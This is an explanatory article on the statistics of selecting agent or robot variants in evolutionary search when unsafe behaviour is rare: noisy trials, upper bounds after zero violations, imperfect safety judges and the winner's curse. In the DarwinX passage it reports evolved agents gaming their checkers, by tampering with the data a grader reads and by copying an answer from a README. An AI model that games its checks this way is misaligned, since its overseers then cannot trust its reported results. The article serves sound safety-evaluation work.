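# Selecting on noisy measurements of rare unsafe behaviour in evolutionary search

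## Evolutionary search with uncertain scores

Evolutionary search is a family of methods for finding good designs. A program makes many variants of a starting design, tests each one, keeps those that score best, and builds the next round from them. The design can be a timetable, a piece of software, the walking controller of a robot, or the instructions and tools around an AI model. The method uses only the scores, so nobody has to understand why one variant beats another. But when chance affects the scores, a lucky variant can score as well as a good one, and the search builds the next round from both.

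The problem is worst when the score measures rare unsafe behaviour. An agent that deletes the wrong files once in 500 runs will usually pass a 20-run test with the same score as a harmless agent.

### The loop and its vocabulary

The *population* is the current set of variants. *Mutation* makes a new variant by altering a copy of an old one, and *recombination* makes one by combining parts of two or more. *Fitness* is the score used to compare variants. *Selection* is the rule that uses fitness to determine which variants survive and which become parents. A *generation* is one round of proposing, testing and selecting variants.

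*Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018) describes a very small case in which each variant is a string of n bits. The algorithm holds a single variant, the *incumbent*. It copies the incumbent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, scores the copy, and replaces the incumbent if the copy scores at least as well. Larger versions keep several parents, make a batch of children, rank parents and children together, and retain the best. Such a scheme is *elitist*, meaning that a variant with a top score stays until enough others outscore it.

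Not every evolutionary search is elitist. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (Astete-Morales, Cauwet and Teytaud, 2018) studies evolution strategies that choose the next parents only from the children, so even an excellent parent lasts one generation. Some recent systems instead keep an *archive* of past variants from which later ones can descend. An elitist search can only improve its incumbent's measured score, so each new incumbent is better than the last if scores are exact, but may be worse if they are noisy.

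### A robot gait and an AI agent

Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005), in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, evolved a trot for Sony's robot dog AIBO by running the search on the robot itself, with a population of 30. Each variant was a list of numbers that set the body's posture and the path and timing of the legs, and mutation slightly changed between one and eight of them. To score a variant, the robot lined itself up with a strip of coloured cloth, ran towards it for seven seconds, and used its own sensors to measure its speed and straightness. The score was the product of the two, or zero if the robot fell. For each mutation, the program picked two variants and replaced the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. A run of 500 evaluations took about 25 hours.

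The same gait could get quite different scores on successive trials, so the team averaged three trials per variant. A bad distance reading still occasionally gave a gait a far higher score than it deserved, and the search drifted towards its poor parameters. To correct this, the team re-tested any variant that had served as a parent four times. In one run the leading gaits ended up so close that the differences between their scores were "mostly a matter of luck", and the population stopped improving.

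*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to an AI agent at Salesforce. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. The loop keeps the model fixed and evolves the *harness* around it, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the stored notes and the control flow that orders the agent's actions. In each generation, a language model reads records of earlier runs, often failed ones, and writes a small edit to a parent's harness. The edited agent then attempts a set of tasks, and on most of the benchmarks a checking program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. A child qualifies if its gains over its parent outweigh its losses and the losses stay within a small tolerance. The archive is structured as a family tree and keeps weak variants too, because combining an edit from one of them with another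 edit may solve a task that neither parent could.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 75.5% to 83.2%. The search screened each child with three attempts per task on a changing subset, then required five attempts on all 89 tasks before a variant could influence the search. Zhang and colleagues justify the extra attempts by arguing that one lucky run can look like a gain in ability.

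Both of these searches select for task performance, but fitness can also include safety. AgentBreeder, which *MOAE* (2026) lists among the methods that evolve agent architectures, accounts for both capability and safety.

### Where the noise comes from

A *trial* is one run of a variant on one test case, and *noise* is the random difference between a variant's measured score and its true average score. Some noise comes from the variant itself, because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but output can vary even at temperature zero because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each configuration,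 the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores were no steadier at temperature zero than at the usual settings. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small differences then grew into different approaches to the problem. The instability is even clearer on single tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of one coding model at temperature zero disagreed on 113 of 980 tasks.

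The choice of test cases adds noise of its own, which would remain even if every variant behaved identically each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. With a different 100 questions, either total could easily have moved by five, so the second model has not shown itself to be better. The two kinds of noise add up exactly:

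total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Adding questions shrinks the first term, but rerunning the same questions shrinks only the second. This is a serious limitation for safety because a variant may behave well in every tested scenario and badly in an untested one. DarwinX has a milder form of the problem. Its screening subsets change, so the raw scores of two variants are not directly comparable.

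Someone or something must also decide whether a trial counts as a *violation*, meaning that the variant did something the safety test counts as unsafe. The robot's accelerometers could detect a fall, but for agents the judge is often another language model, which reads the record of the run and labels it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports one such judge's results on 855 cases. The judge caught 61 of the 62 real breaches of confidentiality and raised 95 false alarms for such breaches. False alarms were also common in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors were for safe runs.

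False alarms do the most damage when the real thing is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the average result of an imperfect judge. In terms of violations, with v for the true *violation rate* (the probability that a trial of the variant ends in a violation), it becomes:

expected measured rate = sensitivity × v + false-alarm rate × (1 − v)

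Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge catches. For the confidentiality judge it is about 98%, and the false-alarm rate is about 12% (95 of 793 safe cases). If this judge labels the trials of a variant with a true violation rate of 1%, the measured rate will average 12.8%. For a variant with a true rate of 0.1%, it will average 12.1%. The tenfold difference in true rates shifts the measured rate by less than one percentage point, because most of the recorded violations are false alarms in both cases.

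More trials do not lower that floor. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes a related point about the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. The usual error bars leave out both, and in the paper's safety and ideology applications they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The understatement gets worse as the amount of data grows.

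Theorists often model all the noise as a single random number added to the true score after each evaluation, which Roostapour and colleagues call posterior noise. This model is reasonable for gait speeds but fits rare violations less well, because the spread of those measurements depends on the violation rate itself.

### What averaging buys

The standard remedy is *resampling*: run the same variant several times and average the results. Suppose that single trials scatter around the true score with variance σ². The variances of independent trials add, so the sum of n trials has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the average and the true score, is the square root of that:

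standard error = σ / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trials, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For example, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 full runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. At 500 tasks per run, that is about 4,500 and 18,000 trials respectively.

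Where a trial has only two outcomes and the event of interest has probability p, the variance σ² equals p(1 − p). The formula then gives these figures:

| True rate | Standard error, 20 trials | Standard error, 80 trials | Error divided by rate, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.18 points | 5.59 points | 0.22 |
| 1% | 2.22 points | 1.11 points | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.71 points | 0.35 points | 7.1 |

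As the event gets rarer, the error shrinks in absolute terms but grows relative to the rate. At a true rate of 1%, the error with 20 trials is more than twice the rate itself, and the usual "plus or minus" reading fails because a rate cannot fall below zero. When no failure has occurred, statisticians instead use an upper bound on the failure rate.

### What a trial costs and what it returns

Quadrupling the number of trials is hard when each trial is slow, as it is on a physical robot. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) allowed up to 60 seconds for each evaluation of a four-legged robot and used only 192 evaluations per experiment. To measure a single gait more reliably, they ran it ten more times.

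Evaluating agents is expensive because one attempt at a programming task can involve many calls to the language model, a search through a code repository and a run of its tests. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about $370, or roughly $6 a trial, and the cost of a full search at about $13,000, most of it for evaluation. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) gives about $22,000 for an earlier system of the same kind. Costs vary a good deal. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, under $2 each, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) calls the cost of designing a variant "almost negligible" beside the cost of evaluating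 it.

The *evaluation budget*, the total number of trials that a search can run, is correspondingly small. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 800 task evaluations for one complete search with an existing method. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let each search propose 80 variants and had 300 test items available. Testing every variant on every item would take 24,000 trials, and their method aims to use about half that number.

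Budgets like these can work for task scores because every trial gives a useful result. A robot covers a measurable distance, and if an agent passes about half the time, either a pass or a fail moves the estimate. A safety trial usually records no violation, which adds little information. Luo and colleagues rate the informativeness of a test item by 4p(1 − p), less a penalty for uncertainty, where p is the probability of full marks. The first term is 1 when p is one half and close to 0 when almost every outcome is the same. It is 0.04 for a safety case with a violation rate of 1%, and 0.004 for one with a rate of 0.1%. Allocating trials to the most informative items is sensible for task scores, but it would give safety cases low priority.

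Violations become harder to measure as evolution makes them rarer. Zhang and colleagues audited their agent on 1,260 web tasks for forbidden shortcuts, such as tampering with the data that the checking program reads. The starting agent had 293 invalid runs and the evolved agent had 17. A sample of twenty trials would typically include four or five violations by the starting agent, but usually none by the evolved one. On Terminal-Bench, the audit confirmed one shortcut in 445 trials, in which the agent copied an answer from the task's published README file. It solved the same task without the shortcut in three of its other four attempts.

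### The running example: 200 variants, 20 trials each

Suppose a search has produced 200 variants of an agent, and the budget allows 20 safety trials for each, or 4,000 in all. Half of the variants have a violation rate of 1% and the other half a rate of 0.1%, but the people running the search don't know this. For simplicity, assume that the trials are independent, the test cases match real use, and the judge never errs, although none of these assumptions holds in real searches. At $370 for 60 trials, the safety testing alone would cost about $25,000.

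Over 10,000 runs in service, a variant from the worse half would commit about 100 violations and one from the better half about 10. But 20 trials can only produce measured rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so the measured rate can't equal either true rate. Many variants will have a *clean record*, meaning no violations in any of their trials, and will tie for first place. Someone then picks one of them, perhaps the one with the best task score, and records "no violations in 20 trials".

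How likely is the selected variant to come from the safer half? And how far is its recorded zero below its true violation rate? The variant with the best measured score tends to be worse than that score suggests, an effect called the *winner's curse*. Both answers also matter for later variants, because in an evolutionary search the selected variant becomes a parent of the next 200.

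## What a few trials can show about a rare failure

A clean record in 20 trials is likely for a safe agent, but also for a fairly unsafe one. If each trial has a probability p of ending in a violation, it has a probability 1 − p of ending without one. The probabilities of independent trials multiply, so:

chance of a clean record in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

In the running example, a variant with a violation rate of 1% shows no violations in 20 trials with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For a variant with a rate of 0.1%, the probability is 98%. About 180 of the 200 variants will therefore tie with a measured rate of zero. A single violation raises a variant's measured rate to 5%, five times the true rate of the worse half.

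A clean record does little to separate the two halves, because it is only 1.2 times as likely from a 0.1% variant as from a 1% variant. Exactly one violation is about 8 times as likely from the 1% variant. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the same comparison between a model with a given rate of harmful outputs and one with half that rate, using a test of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. If the higher rate is 0.01%, a single harmful output provides about 26 times as much information as a clean record.

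### The upper bound after zero violations

If 20 trials produce no failures, the standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives an error of zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show error bars shrinking to zero in this way on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use.

A better approach is to ask how high the violation rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the answer comes from solving

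(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so this value is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small medical trials. It is the zero-violation case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution, the exact probabilities for the number of events in n independent trials. For k violations, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. With 20 trials, one violation raises the bound from 13.9% to 21.6%.

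| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | 3/n | Chance of a clean record at 1% | Chance of a clean record at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5% |

The third column uses the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials with no violations. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes ten times as many trials.

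Small tests can be useful when the rate to beat is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the trial has shown with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Twenty clean trials would be good evidence of improvement over DarwinX's starting agent, which took forbidden shortcuts in 23% of its audited web tasks, but they cannot show whether a variant's rate is 1% or 0.1%.

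The 95% describes how often the method works over many repeated tests, not the chance that this variant's rate is below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same distinction when applying the formula to a detector's false alarms. Calculating a probability for this variant requires a prior, which is a view of how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a uniform prior, which after 20 clean trials gives a 95% chance that the rate is below 13.3%. This is close to the earlier bound, but the uniform prior treats a violation rate near 50% as being as plausible as one near 0.1%, which few developers would believe of an agent they were about to release.

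The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every violation will eventually collect 20 clean trials in a row from almost any variant. Picking one variant out of many with clean records causes a related problem, the winner's curse again.

### Telling a 1% variant from a 0.1% variant

An evolutionary search has to compare variants, which is a different task from bounding the rate of one. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for the number of trials that each of two variants needs:

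n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0109 / 0.000081, or about 1,060 trials per variant. With that many trials each, the running example's whole budget of 4,000 trials would cover fewer than four of the 200 variants. At about $6 a trial, each variant would cost roughly $6,500 to test.

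This figure is rough because the formula treats the measured rates as if they followed a bell curve. In 1,060 trials the safer variant has only about one violation on average. It has none about 35% of the time, and a second violation doubles its measured rate. The correction for small counts in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* raises the requirement to about 1,270. The estimate is only precise enough to say that each variant needs about a thousand trials.

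Smaller differences take more prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test for improvement. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, and none gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Testing whether a variant's failure rate is below a fixed threshold takes fewer trials than ranking variants. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a variant must complete 299 trials without a failure, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of doing so. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and a variant exactly at that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Methods like importance sampling can measure such low rates with fewer trials by making the failure more common during the test and then correcting the estimate.

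### Trials that repeat one another

All these figures depend on the trials being independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers supplied as sealed software. To keep the trials independent, it resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every run and draws new noise each time. Agent tests often rerun a handful of scenarios instead. Suppose the 20 trials are five runs of each of four scenarios. If the scenario completely determines whether the agent misbehaves, the 20 clean trials count as only four, and the upper bound is 53% instead of 14%.

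Real cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials from each source, such as a scenario or template, and ρ is the correlation between trials from the same source. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another. When they came from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was about 0.74, so the design effect was 7.7 and the 100 problems were about as informative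 as 13 independent ones.

The correlation isn't always so strong. For programming tasks from the same code repository, Qiu found a value of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 chosen at random. But a clean record can't show how correlated its trials are, because they all have the same result. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar problems. For a safety test, those earlier results would need to include some violations.

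Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can be used directly in the formula for independent trials, and a "0%" reported without the number of trials gives no bound.

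### Test cases unlike those met in use

The upper bound applies only to cases like those in the test. An agent might delete the wrong files whenever the disk is full, and never otherwise. If the disk is full in 2% of real tasks but in none of the test cases, the agent's violation rate in real use is 2%, however many test trials it passes.

Even a small gap in test coverage can account for most of the bound on the violation rate. Suppose the test cases represent 95% of real use and nobody knows how the agent behaves in the other 5%. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound for the tested part is 0.1%. The untested part could consist entirely of violations, so the bound for real use is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. More trials of the same kind would barely lower it.

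Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, where higher means more alike, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This gap is a reason to doubt that clean results on the test prompts carry over to everyday use, but it doesn't show how much violation rates would differ. The comparison also covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what a deliberate attacker would write.

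### A judge that misses violations

A violation that the judge misses also counts as a clean trial. When a judge raises no false alarms, the earlier formula for an imperfect judge reduces to sensitivity × v, where v is the true violation rate. A record with no flags puts the usual upper bound on that product, and dividing that bound by the sensitivity gives the bound on v. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the full formula for v.

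In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model judging agents' transcripts missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a grading system with rule-based checks had caught, which gives it a catch rate of 56%. If that judge finds no violations in 20 trials, the upper bound on the true rate is 13.9% / 0.56, or about 25%. Showing that a rate is below 1% would take 538 unflagged trials instead of 299. These figures are only rough, because the catch rate is estimated from just 27 violations. If a judge caught only one violation in five, as the one in *Catching One in Five* (2026) did, 20 unflagged trials would leave an upper bound of about 70%.

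The rule-based checks matched the exact parameters of the agent's actions against forbidden patterns. The language model still missed the same 12 violations when given the full server logs. A programmed check therefore works better than a language model when a violation has a precise definition, such as writing to a forbidden folder.

False alarms, by contrast, make clean records rare even for safe variants. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* missed only 2 of 177 unsafe responses from agents with a memory, but it also flagged 112 of the 678 safe ones, or about 17%. At that rate, a perfectly safe variant would have only a 3% chance of getting through 20 trials without a flag.

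### Dangerous tasks with several steps

Some harmful outcomes require an agent to carry out several steps in order, and agents succeed at the whole sequence too rarely for the rate to be measured directly. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues divided such tasks into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state before each one. On a task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone. Success is the unsafe outcome here, so forty failures in forty runs mean that no unsafe outcome was observed.

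In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts in service such a record could support. They required 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task was at most 1%, and counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record supports only 10.

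If all four milestones have the same success rate p, the highest value of p consistent with the record is 8.8%, found by solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

An agent that loses all its progress after a failure has to succeed four times in a row to complete the task. In B attempts, such a run can end at any of B − 3 attempts, from the fourth to the last. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴. With p⁴ = 0.006% and 169 attempts, this is 166 × 0.006%, just under 1%.

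An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere in the sequence. There are 210 ways to choose which four of ten attempts succeed, and in only seven of them are the four successes consecutive. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and over 1% in 11. In 169 attempts, this agent would almost certainly finish the task.

If each attempt completes a milestone with probability p and success is rare, the chance of completing k milestones in B attempts is about Bpᵏ when failure erases all progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! when the agent keeps its progress. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles that chance if progress is erased but multiplies it by about 16 if progress is kept. Tasks with checkpoints that save only some of the progress fall in between. A coding agent whose files survive a failed attempt may be closer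 to the case where progress is kept, so testers need to know what a failure erases before they can interpret the trial results.

Both results also assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone never rises above the tested rate, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause breaks this assumption. Suppose 8.8% of deployments have a faulty permission setting, and the agent passes every milestone with it and none without it. Separate tests in fresh environments would show a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, but the agent would also pass all four in 8.8% of deployments, nearly nine times the 1% limit. The forty separate failures could not have revealed this.

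## How selection favours lucky and under-tested variants

An unbiased test scores a variant too high on some runs and too low on others, but correctly on average. The highest score among many variants is too high on average, because variants that were lucky in testing are more likely to rank first. Selecting the top scorer therefore introduces a bias even when every individual test is unbiased.

### The best of many noisy scores

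Suppose that K variants are equally good and that each measured score is the true score plus bell-shaped noise with standard error e. If one score falls below some level x with probability F(x), all K fall below it with probability F(x) multiplied by itself K times. That probability shrinks as K grows, so the top score climbs:

average top score = true score + κ × e

Here κ is the average maximum of K draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

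| Variants compared (K) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler published the figures for up to ten options in a 2006 paper on business decisions, which named the effect the "optimizer's curse". *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints them and adds a short proof that works for unequal variants and any unbiased noise. The variant with the top measured score, the winner, has a measured score at least as high as that of the truly best variant, and a true score no higher. The winner's measured score therefore exceeds its true score by at least as much as the best variant's does. Because the measurements are unbiased, the best variant's excess averages zero, so the winner's excess averages zero or more.

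The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions and tenders, where the lowest bidder is often the contractor who most underestimated the cost. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the error lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision to pick the winner. If every variant has had the same number of equally noisy trials and nothing else distinguishes them, the top scorer is still the best choice.

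The bias is smaller when the variants' true scores differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulate three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gaps are one standard error, the best option gets the top score 73% of the time, and the top score is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average (the original paper printed 0.22 because of a simulation error). When the gaps are three standard errors, the average overstatement falls to 0.07. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that the top score exceeds the best variant's true score by the most when all the variants are equal. Evolutionary search often comes close to this worst case, because children that differ from one parent by small mutations will have similar true scores.

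Luck does less harm when all the variants share it. In Smith and Winkler's 2006 example, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only 50% of the time and there is no bias on average. Testing all variants on the same cases therefore reduces this bias, because an easy set of cases raises every score.

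### How much of the winner's lead is real

Now let the true scores differ from variant to variant with variance s², and let the noise have variance e². The measured scores then have variance s² + e². The best straight-line prediction of a true score from a measured one has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the measured score. The covariance is s², because the noise is unrelated to the true score. This gives:

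h² = s² / (s² + e²)

expected true advantage = h² × measured advantage

When a variant is selected for its good score, part of its measured lead over the average variant is usually luck. That part tends to disappear on a new test, an effect called regression to the mean.

Animal and plant breeders use the same relation, the *breeder's equation*, R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the *heritability*. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives the equation from the regression of offspring on parents. If the rams and ewes chosen for breeding are all ten kilograms heavier than the average for their sex and h² is 0.3, their adult offspring should be about three kilograms heavier than average.

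Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, connect the breeder's equation to Smith and Winkler's result. The winner's measured lead averages κ√(s² + e²), and a fraction 1 − h² of that lead is luck. Suppose 200 agents have true pass rates that average 50%, with a standard deviation (s) of 3 points. With 20 trials each, the noise (e) is 11.2 points and h² is about 7%. The winner will measure roughly 32 points above average, but its true pass rate will be only about 2 points above average. With 80 trials each, h² rises to 22%, the measured lead shrinks to about 17 points, and the real lead grows to about 4.

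Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions. Each generation produced four rewrites, which they also scored on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions for selection, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals was real, depending on the Qwen model and the task. They then examined 72 first-generation rewrites that separate loops had accepted as improvements. The measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 questions (9.0 predicted) and 0.1 points with 256 (1.3 predicted). The predictions were close only on average, and some individual settings were off by several points. The model also doesn't cover later generations that reuse the same questions.

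Keeping a change only when it scores better than the incumbent makes the overstatement worse if most changes are harmful. Every harmful change accepted under this rule is logged as an improvement. For example, a rewrite that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error will still score better about 16% of the time, and its measured gain will then be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

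Comparing the selected variant's gain with the gain luck alone would produce is a useful check. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did this for GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on failures. On a question-answering benchmark, the best of nine prompts gained 1.3 points over the starting prompt on 100 questions, less than the 2.6 points it would typically gain even if no prompt were better than the starting one. On a mathematics benchmark, the best of three gained 6.0 points. Luck alone would produce a gain that large less than one time in twenty, and most of the improvement remained on separate test questions.

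### When the best possible score is a clean record

Rare violations break the bell-curve formula because no variant can score better than zero. Take 50 variants that each misbehave in 10% of trials, and test each one 20 times. The noise has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the formula puts the best measured rate at 10 − 2.25 × 6.7, or about −5%. In reality the best rate stops at zero, and several variants will probably share it. One variant has a clean record with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so about six of the 50 should have one. The chance that at least one does is

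1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The search will almost certainly return a variant with no observed violations, even though every variant misbehaves in 10% of trials. Reducing the chance of this to below 5% would take 66 trials per variant, or nearly 700 if the true rate were 1%.

In the running example, about 82 of the 100 variants with a 1% violation rate have clean records after 20 trials, as do about 98 of the 100 with a 0.1% rate. Discarding every variant with a violation therefore lowers the share of 1% variants only from 50% to about 45%, so a variant picked at random from those that remain has about a 55% chance of being one of the safer ones.

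The average violation rate in the whole population is 0.55%. Variants with no recorded violations have an average true rate of 0.51%, so selecting them reduces the true rate by only about 7%, even though their measured rate is zero. The breeder's equation gives almost the same answer, since the variance of the true rates is about 7% of the variance of the measured rates.

### Why under-tested variants come first

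So far every variant has had the same number of trials. In many searches, though, variants that stay in the archive collect results over several rounds and end up with far more trials than new ones. The variants with the fewest trials have the noisiest scores, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

The same pattern appears among schools. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a study of Pennsylvania schools in which six of the 50 top scorers were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. A school with few pupils can have an unusually good or bad average through luck alone.

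A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which this changes the decision. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of their contents. One estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of these boxes actually hold 45 coins, so a person who picks the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50.

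For violations, compare a variant with none in 5 trials to a variant with one in 500. The raw rates are 0% and 0.2%, so a search that ranks by raw rate prefers the first. But five clean trials are compatible with almost any violation rate up to 45%. Averaging over the plausible rates brings this uncertainty into the comparison. If the tester's prior has the form of a beta distribution with parameters a and b, *Bayesian Inference* gives the average of the updated distribution, the *posterior mean*, after x violations in n trials:

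posterior mean = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the estimated violation rate is 1/7, or 14%, for the variant with five clean trials and 2/502, or 0.4%, for the variant with one violation in 500 trials. The second variant now ranks as safer than the first.

This adjustment is an example of *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards what was expected before the test and pulls hardest on estimates with little data behind them. For bell-shaped noise the formula is:

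adjusted score = average + b × (measured score − average), where b = s² / (s² + e²)

The factor b is h² calculated with each variant's own noise e. Shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing the order when all variants have the same noise, but a well-tested variant can overtake an under-tested one when the noise differs. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts, applies this correction to the changes the method adopted in live use. The measured gains from those changes had combined to 29.4%, which *SAGE* describes as optimistic. The noise was larger than the spread of the true effects, so the correction removes more than half of a typical lead.

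How well shrinkage works depends on the prior. Suppose the tester expects violation rates around 0.1% and uses a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 999. The variant with five clean trials now gets an estimate of 1/1,005, or 0.10%, and the variant with one violation in 500 trials gets 2/1,500, or 0.13%, so the under-tested variant is ahead again. Among priors with a = 1, the order switches when the expected rate is about 0.2%, and the tester can't tell from the two records whether the expected rate should be above or below that.

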